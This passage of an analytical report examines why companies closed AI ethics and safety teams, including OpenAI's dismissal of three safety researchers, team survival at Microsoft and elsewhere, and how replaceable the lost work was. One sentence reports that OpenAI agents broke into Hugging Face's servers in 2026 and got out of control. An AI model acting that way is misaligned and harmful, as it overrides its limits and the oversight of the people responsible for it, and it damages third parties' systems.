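
The system cards for models released after July are the best place to look for such tests. Comparing them with earlier cards can show whether OpenAI still covers biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, uses tests of similar difficulty and explains why it dropped any. The first cards after the change may describe evaluations that began under the old arrangement, so later cards are better evidence.

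OpenAI publishes these evaluations with its model releases, so a gap in publications is a poor sign of whether the work has stopped. If OpenAI released a major new model without reporting any cyber tests, that single omission would be stronger evidence than several months without a release.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. They made the dispute public on 8 October by posting a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

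OpenAI replied the next day that it had investigated thoroughly and found that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

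Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He objected that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

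In Balesni's case, at least, the disagreement is over whether the information he shared was still sensitive and whether he was allowed to share it. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who cause it trouble.

The dismissals didn't close a team, and OpenAI could assign other staff to the same work. The greater risk to research may be that employees become less willing to cooperate with outsiders. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. An outside auditor of the kind AVERI proposes would need employees to explain what isn't in the documents. If employees think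 they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, formal access will be much less useful.

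## Whether and why research-lab groups lasted longer than product teams

In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which advised product designers, but it kept a group in its research division that studies fairness. This suggests that ethics groups last longer in research divisions than in product divisions, but Google's Ethical AI team, which lost both its leaders, and OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team were also research groups. If the pattern is generally true, the studies most likely to stop are those that need early access to products.

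### Microsoft's fairness group

Microsoft's research group is called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Kate Crawford founded it with Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz. In a podcast by Microsoft Research (2018), Crawford said the group was "coming into its third year" and had four members, so it probably began around 2015. One of its early subjects was software that experiments on its users. For example, a navigation app may send some drivers by a slower route to spread the traffic, and the group asked how someone taking a sick child to hospital could refuse.

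Microsoft Research's FATE group still existed in 2026. Its web page, *FATE* (2017), which Microsoft last updated in May 2026, lists eight people, including Crawford and Wallach. Five of them also worked on *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. The review is better evidence that the group survived, because Microsoft could have left the web page online after the group broke up. An undated version of the page lists 11 people, so the group may have shrunk.

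Wallach founded a second group, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), in 2022. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC*, the center measures the risks and performance of AI systems, publishes research and works with product teams. The two groups share a founder and collaborate closely, so they are closer to one surviving case than two.

### Comparing lifetimes

| Team | Division | Start | End | Lifetime |
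|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FATE | Research | About 2015 | Still active in 2026 | About 11 years so far |
| Microsoft, STAC | Research | 2022 | Still listed | About four years so far |
| Google, Ethical AI | Research | Unconfirmed | Not closed; both leaders gone by February 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Research | July 2023 | May 2024 | Ten months |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Product | 2017 or earlier | March 2023 | At least five years |
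| Amazon, ethical AI unit at Twitch | Product | Unconfirmed | March 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| Twitter, META | Mixed | April 2021 or earlier | November 2022 | At least 18 months |

The table omits Meta's two closed teams because their place in the company is unconfirmed. It also omits OpenAI's policy teams, which were neither research-lab groups nor tied to a product. Of the teams with known dates, both the longest-lived and the shortest-lived were in research divisions.

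If FATE and STAC count as one case and Twitter's team counts as a product team, two of the three research groups survived and none of the three product teams did. If the type of group made no difference, all 15 possible pairs of survivors would be equally likely. Three of those pairs consist of two research groups, so chance would produce this result 20% of the time. If Google's team counts as closed because it lost its leaders, FATE is the only survivor, and the figure rises to 50%.

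The way the teams were chosen is a bigger problem than how few there are. The three product teams are in the table because the press reported their closure, while FATE is there because it survived. Surviving product teams are also hard to find, since they rarely publish and journalists seldom report that a company has kept a team.

Missing some of the surviving product teams could make product teams seem to close more often than they did. Suppose there were 20 product teams and ten research groups, and half of each closed. Someone who found every research group through its papers and every closed product team through the news, but only two of the ten surviving product teams, would conclude that 83% of product teams had closed, compared with 50% of research groups. A fair test would list every ethics team at a set of companies on one date, such as 1 January 2020, and then follow all of them.

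The two Microsoft teams are easier to compare because they belonged to the same company in the same year. Size could explain why Microsoft cut the ethics and society team, since at its peak it was several times as large as FATE and cutting it saved more money. But size is a poor explanation for the closure, because Microsoft had already reduced the team to a handful of people.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

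*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) offers some evidence on why ethics teams close. It is based on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half were at social-media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to businesses. The study excluded researchers who had nothing to do with products, so it can't show whether research groups were any safer from closure.

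The participants had little formal power. Many spent much of their time looking for product teams willing to work with them, and they found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. One who was brought in before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Several lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. Another participant said such teams existed "under very fragile circumstances" and that a company could wipe out their work overnight.

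Earlier interview studies reached similar conclusions. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarise them, Rakova and colleagues blamed weak decision-making and haphazard priorities, and Ali and colleagues found that companies' ethics principles and structures often had little effect on their products.

Such complaints are common. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025, and more than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Most of the evidence comes from what staff told researchers. The review includes 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants, but only two controlled experiments and three studies that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. Staff who want more resources may exaggerate how badly their companies treat them, though agreement across so many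 studies makes it unlikely that they invented the problem.

The review also describes progress. Companies have created more specialised jobs, and checks that once depended on a few enthusiasts have become routine. In one of the few studies to follow the same people over time, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They said AI ethics had become a more important issue. Ethics work could therefore become more common even while individual teams remained easy to close.

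These studies provide little evidence about companies such as OpenAI. Deng and colleagues write that researchers still need to study other places, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because their speed and the stakes involved may create different problems.

### Why product teams might be easier to close

An ethics team in a product division can delay a release, which gives managers a reason to get rid of it. Ahlawat and colleagues found frequent conflicts over timing, because product teams planned two weeks to three months ahead and ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team considered the ability to handle them a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

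These accounts show that ethics teams caused friction but usually lost the argument. A team that can't stop a release doesn't delay the company much. The explanation fits Microsoft best, because the company was hurrying to release products based on OpenAI's models.

Fear of lawsuits is another possible motive. Product reviews produce documents showing what a company knew about a risk before release, and someone suing the company could demand to see them. None of the companies gave this as a reason for closing a team, but they would be unlikely to admit it. In the interviews, legal risk mostly helped ethics staff. One participant said that one lawyer citing regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Research groups also create records, and critics can read their published papers without suing.

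A research group may be safer because its managers judge it by its papers, and most papers place no burden on product teams. A FATE project shows the freedom this can give researchers. In a podcast by Microsoft Research (2025), Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan recall planning to improve Fairlearn, software that helps developers check whether a model treats groups of people fairly. An intern, Ken Holstein, first interviewed developers at Microsoft and elsewhere. Many worked on problems that the usual fairness measures didn't fit, or lacked the data to calculate them. The researchers never did the design work and instead published a paper on the gap between research and practice. A product team that abandoned its planned tool would have found it harder to call the project a success.

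The two troubled research groups had lost some of this protection. Google's Ethical AI team criticised a technology central to the company's plans, and Superalignment needed large amounts of computing power that OpenAI could use for other work. Perhaps research groups last while they are cheap and don't threaten an important product. But it is easy to find an explanation that fits three cases once their outcomes are known. FATE may also have survived because it was useful. Wortman Vaughan says in the podcast that its members' research was "feeding directly into company policy".

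Reorganisations may most affect teams that no revenue-earning manager will defend. One of Ahlawat's participants recalled, "We had no actual responsibility for any product." Another company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer informally took over some of the work. But research groups don't earn revenue either, so this can't explain why they would last longer. Microsoft once closed its whole Silicon Valley research laboratory. Microsoft Research explained in its *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every organisation in the company "has to participate in the job reductions".

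Legal requirements would, if anything, make product work last longer, because laws and settlements usually apply to products in use. For example, Meta's system for balancing the audience of housing ads kept running after the company dispersed its Responsible AI team. Ahlawat and colleagues also heard of entire teams that documented models or addressed unfair ad delivery to comply with the law.

This protection covers the task that the law requires, and a company can drop a team's other research to make room for it without closing the team. One participant had worked on transparency and on explaining AI decisions before the team switched to compliance. The participant said the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

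### Central and embedded teams

Some companies that closed central teams said that responsibility work belongs with the people who build products. There is a good case for this, because a central team may learn about a product too late to change it. Interview participants often relied on personal contacts to find out about upcoming products. At one company, ethics review began as voluntary, and staff were "banging on virtual doors" to persuade people to use it. With support from the company's leaders, it became compulsory, like the existing privacy and security reviews.

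Some ethics teams also built fairness measures into the software engineers use for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Engineers can then see a change's effects on fairness alongside its effects on the business, without contacting an ethics team.

Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible-AI efforts are "more durable" when companies build them into product reviews, model tests and launch decisions. Most of these researchers belong to a research group themselves, so they aren't simply recommending their own kind of team. But "durable" here describes the work, and a built-in check can outlast the team that invented it. They also infer this mainly from studies in which staff complained of short deadlines and small budgets. The inference is reasonable, but their review doesn't compare how long embedded and separate teams lasted.

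The case against embedding is that product managers still decide what to do with the results. An interviewee who had worked on a fairness measure for A/B tests said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Managers also tend to neglect problems that affect few users. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that such content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main goals. Under time pressure, companies chose quick fixes. One added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

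Central and embedded staff can also help each other. Sarah Bird, who later led responsible-AI work in Microsoft's Azure AI product group, was looking for customers to try software that learns by testing different choices on people. Some suggested using it for job interviews and insurance claims. According to Microsoft, Bird began to ask whether such experiments were ethical, and discussions with FATE led to a joint research project. Bird noticed the problem while working with customers, and FATE could study it at length. If a company moves all its ethics researchers into product teams, it may notice just as many problems but have nobody free to study the difficult ones.

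### Telling integration from dilution

Integrated work continues closer to the products, while diluted work continues in name but with less time, expertise or influence. Neither a company's announcement nor a count of its reviews shows which has happened. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts procedures that satisfy regulators but change little in practice.

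Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, which is how often a company approves product updates that exceed a limit on bias. Suppose that in the year before a central team closes, 40 updates exceed the limit and the company releases ten of them unchanged. In the year after, embedded staff find 80 such updates and the company releases 60 unchanged. The staff have found twice as many problems, but the company has corrected or stopped only 20 updates, down from 30. That would be evidence of dilution if the limit and the way of measuring bias stayed the same.

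Staffing records would also help if they showed how much time people spent on the work. A company could truthfully say that ten engineers are responsible for it when each gives it 10% of their time, which adds up to one full-time employee. It also matters whether embedded staff can take a disagreement to someone outside the product division. If they can only take it to the manager whose launch they want to delay, they are less independent than a central team, even if they have better information.

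Projects that take longer than a product team's planning period would provide the most revealing evidence of what happened to the research. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that such projects tended to lose priority repeatedly unless the product team included them in its formal goals. If former members of a central team still complete year-long studies after moving to product teams, the company has probably integrated their research.

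## The argument that little irreplaceable work was lost

A company can end research without much loss if the research was weak, or if somebody else would have done it anyway. A sceptic about the harm of the closures could argue as follows:

1. The teams produced little.
2. Other people could produce what the teams did, and they have.
3. Companies kept the work that their products needed.
4. Closing the teams therefore cost little.

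The conclusion follows if each piece of research was minor, matched by outsiders or kept by the company. To refute the argument, a critic has to find work that was valuable, that outsiders can't match and that the company had no reason to keep.

### Who doubts the value of the teams

The best-known doubters each support only part of this argument, and for different reasons.

One view is that some of the work was premature. In May 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher, almost certainly Jan Leike, wrote that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, replied that people first needed a rough idea of how to build something cleverer than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. If LeCun was right, little was lost when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, because researchers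 could do the work later, with a better idea of the systems involved.

That objection has become weaker. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 got out of control without being smarter than people in every way. Many researchers also disagreed with LeCun at the time. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The objection also doesn't apply to the ethics teams, which studied products already in use or about to be.

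The objection that ethics research is political has no bearing on whether others could replace the work, and none of the companies publicly gave it as a reason for closing a team. Twitter's study of political amplification compared audience sizes, and readers can check its method whatever they think of the researchers' politics.

Others regard corporate ethics work as public relations. According to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Ben Wagner, an AI researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, described an ethics board at Google as "ethics-washing", a show of ethics that helps a company avoid regulation. But an ethics board is easier to set up for show than a research team, and a company may pay for research for good publicity and still get honest results. Google tried to keep its researchers' names off the paper on language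 models, which suggests that they weren't just producing publicity.

The last group thinks people outside the companies should do this work. In an open letter, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care most about safety to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that the companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives a similar reason for moving to METR.

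Bengio and Benton both want more safety research. Bengio concedes that company staff have "vastly more information and resources" than outsiders, and Benton complains that outsiders can't see what the companies' most advanced systems are doing. Their arguments support moving research out of companies only if the companies also give outsiders more access.

### Did the teams produce little?

The best evidence for this premise is *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, by Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024). They compared about 680,000 papers by companies that held AI patents with 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities, all published from 2010 to 2022. Only 34.5% of the companies that published AI research published any on responsible AI. The leading companies produced much less of it than of conventional AI research, and less than the leading universities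 did. Company papers also covered fewer topics and discussed moral and environmental questions less often.

These figures describe companies in general, many of which probably never had a team like Google's or Twitter's. Ahmed and colleagues add that some leading companies published about as much responsible-AI research as elite universities. Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so counting papers understates their staff's work.

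Ahmed and colleagues also searched 32 million citations in American patents and found that companies' patents rarely cite research on responsible AI, which suggests that the research had little influence on what companies invented. But the data end in 2022, which is probably too early to tell. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, estimate that such papers take more than eight years on average to reach a patent, and most research on fairness in AI is newer than that. Patents are also unlikely to show the influence of research that persuades a company not to build something.

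Papers vary widely in influence, so counting them is a poor way to measure it. Septiandri and colleagues examined 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022. Patents cited 27 of the 557 papers on fairness (4.8%), but those 27 received 25.5% of the academic citations to the fairness papers. Universities had more impact than companies overall, but Google was among the leading institutions for research on both fairness and accountability. Septiandri and colleagues also note that a draft of the European Union's AI Act mentioned model cards and datasheets, both of which members of Google's Ethical AI team had helped to invent.

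Company research on safety attracts even more attention. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading universities. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since researchers may notice a famous company's papers more. Still, the claim that the teams produced little fits the average company much better than the best-known teams.

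### Could others produce the same work?

Silva's November 2026 survey of papers at ten AI conferences found that the mix of ethics topics stayed stable, with fairness making up about 40% of ethics papers and privacy about 22%. This gives the sceptics some support, because some of the main topics might have shrunk if the closures had badly damaged ethics research.

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled from 2020 to 2025, while the number of all accepted papers roughly tripled, so the stable mix does not hide a general decline. The one sign of weakness is that ethics had slipped to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences by 2025, though these conferences were growing so fast that this share still amounted to 836 papers.

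This shows that the field is healthy, but not that anyone replaced the closed teams' work. Silva doesn't break the papers down by employer and leaves out preprints, workshop papers and companies' own reports. If a company's researchers stopped studying its live products, and academics published the same number of fairness papers using public datasets instead, the share of papers on fairness wouldn't change, even though nobody would be studying the products.

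Research on deployed systems, which company staff are best placed to do, is also rare. Only 4.8% of the ethics papers, or about 200 in six years, used evidence from such systems. A team that published five such studies would have added about 2.5% to that total but only about 0.1% to all ethics papers. Its closure could therefore matter a great deal for research on deployed systems without visibly affecting the field as a whole.

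*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such work is scarce. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviews with 17 of them, about studies that collect data directly from people. In every discipline compared, researchers valued such studies more than they carried them out, and they especially wanted to do more in real settings instead of laboratories. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and participants.

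One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, so the same money could have paid for 300 of them. Outsiders with limited budgets will replace the cheaper work first. A company already has users and records of what they do, though it still has to pay its researchers.

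Bo and colleagues conclude that companies' large-scale data on how people use their products is extremely valuable. Twitter's amplification study is the clearest example, because it needed both viewing records and a control group that only Twitter had.

The interviewees also doubted the credibility of company research. A policy manager at a non-profit said that companies have "business incentives" to make their models look robust. The manager thought it was a problem that people trust companies' evidence just because those companies employ the best scientists. Two interviewees mentioned Facebook's 2014 experiment on the spread of emotions among its users as an ethical failure. One of them thought companies doing risky research should behave more like academics and not rely on internal A/B tests.

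These doubts strengthen the case for outside research, but outsiders can't check a company's claims without some of its data. The doubts also apply less to studies that embarrass the company, such as those Twitter published on biased photo cropping and political amplification. Readers have less reason to suspect a company of inventing such results, although they can't know whether it has buried worse ones.

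The interviews are better evidence of how outsiders see company research than of what company researchers can do. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and about 71% of survey respondents were academics. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and the interview volunteers were probably already interested in research with people.

### Did companies keep what their products needed?

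Companies often continued such work. Microsoft still reviews AI products before release, and OpenAI used its interpretability tools to investigate misbehaving models until at least December 2025.

But the public may need a safeguard that the company doesn't. A company needs one if customers, courts or regulators would otherwise cause it trouble. The artists whose work Bing Image Creator could imitate, for example, weren't necessarily Microsoft's customers. So even if a company kept what it needed for its product, the public may still have lost something.

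The value of internal work is also hard to see when it prevents harm, because a product that never appears leaves no paper to count and no victims to interview. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) describes some rare public examples:

- **Credit scoring.** In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to help it decide whom to lend money to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously rejected the project because an AI system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. It also ruled out similar deals until Google could resolve the problem.
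- **Reading emotions.** A panel of senior Google executives and engineers blocked new features that infer people's feelings from their faces, partly because expressions mean different things in different cultures.
- **Imitating voices.** Microsoft debated for more than two years whether to release software that could copy a voice from a short sample. It released the product in 2021 but required proof that the speaker had agreed.
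- **Detecting fevers and masks.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM refused to adapt its face-recognition technology for a client that wanted to spot people with fevers or face coverings. Its ethics board decided that checking people by hand would intrude less on their privacy.

Review panels made these decisions, not the closed teams, and a panel can keep working after a company closes a research team, which supports the sceptics. But panels depend on other people's research. Google's cloud committee, for example, told sales staff that credit products would have to wait until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. If a company closes the team that might do this research, its panel may have to refuse useful products for longer or approve them with less evidence.

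It is also unclear how much harm the vetoes prevented. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, so the financial firm could probably find another supplier. If it did, Google's refusal did not protect the borrowers. The accounts of the vetoes come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had little reason to describe the times they were overruled. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe doubted that such committees could become truly independent and favoured outside oversight.

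### The training of specialists

Closing a team also ends the training it provided, another loss that a count of papers misses. Someone who has spent two years persuading engineers to change a product knows things that are hard to learn from a paper. Members keep their skills when a team closes. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between companies and universities, and several former members of the closed teams now advise or teach others. The loss comes later because newcomers can no longer learn the work by joining those teams.

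Universities can train some of these people, but not always in the same skills. Several researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues said their supervisors or institutions discouraged studies involving people. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Fellowships at companies and non-profits train many junior safety researchers, but mostly in technical methods. People who want to study a product's effects on its users therefore have fewer places to learn than people who want to study the inside of a model.

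Nobody seems to have counted how many specialists the closed teams trained or where such specialists train now, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Estimating replaceability

An investigator can estimate how replaceable a closed team was by checking how much of its past work outsiders matched independently. That past work survives the closure, but the share outsiders matched is a guide to how much of the team's future work others would have done.

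Suppose a team produced ten outputs. Outsiders matched seven within two years and two more with weaker data, but never matched the last. These numbers are invented. The investigator gives each output a value and a match score, which is 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a match with weaker data and 0 for no match. Then

replaceability = sum of (value × match score) ÷ sum of values

If all ten outputs are equally valuable, the result is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The team looks 80% replaceable, and a sceptic could reasonably say that little would be lost if it closed.

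Now suppose the unmatched output was worth 20 times as much as each of the others. It might have been the only measurement of how a platform affects elections, while the others were small improvements to existing methods. The total value is then 29, and replaceability falls to 8 ÷ 29, or about 0.28. Most of the value was irreplaceable, even though the number of matched outputs is the same. In this example, the team is less than half replaceable whenever the unmatched output is worth more than seven ordinary ones.

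Differences of that size are realistic. In the data from Septiandri and colleagues, fairness papers cited by patents averaged about 6.7 times as many academic citations as the others. If the unmatched output were worth 6.7 ordinary ones, replaceability would be 0.51. Citations are only a rough guide to value, but a gap this large makes it unsafe to treat all outputs as equal.

A valuable output can be easy to replace. A good idea that needs no special data attracts imitators, as model cards did. But an output that is valuable because of data nobody else has will also be hard to match. The investigator therefore has to judge each output's value separately from how hard it was to replace, preferably before finding out which ones outsiders matched.

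Three other choices can change the estimate:

- **Independence.** Later research on model cards builds on the Google team's paper. It shows that others can continue the work, but not that they would have invented model cards themselves. Counting such research as a match makes the team look too replaceable.
- **Delay.** If each of the seven fully matched outputs lost half its value because the match came late, the estimate with equal values would fall from 0.8 to 0.45. A new format for documentation may be almost as useful two years later, but a warning about a product is of little use after the launch.
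- **Unpublished work.** A list of papers leaves out private advice and abandoned products. If these are harder for outsiders to match than papers, the estimate will be too high.

### Where the argument holds

The sceptical argument is strongest for research that needs only public material and weakest for potentially embarrassing measurements of a company's own products. Outsiders lack the data for those measurements, and the company has little reason to continue them. There may be few such studies, so sceptics who count studies will tend to underestimate the loss.

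| Kind of work | Can others match it? | Does the company have a reason to keep it? | Was little lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation formats and criticism of published models | Yes | Sometimes | Probably |
| Methods for supervising and interpreting models | Mostly, given enough computing power | Yes, if they improve its products | Probably, apart from work that needs private data |
| Checks that laws or customers require | Only from outside | Yes | Probably for the checks; less clear for the research behind them |
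| Measurements of how live products affect people | Usually with weaker data | Often not | No, where the company stopped measuring |
| Advice that changes or stops a product before release | Rarely | Only if it also serves the company | Unknown without internal records |
| Training specialists | Partly, and more easily for technical safety research | Only for the skills it wants | Unknown |
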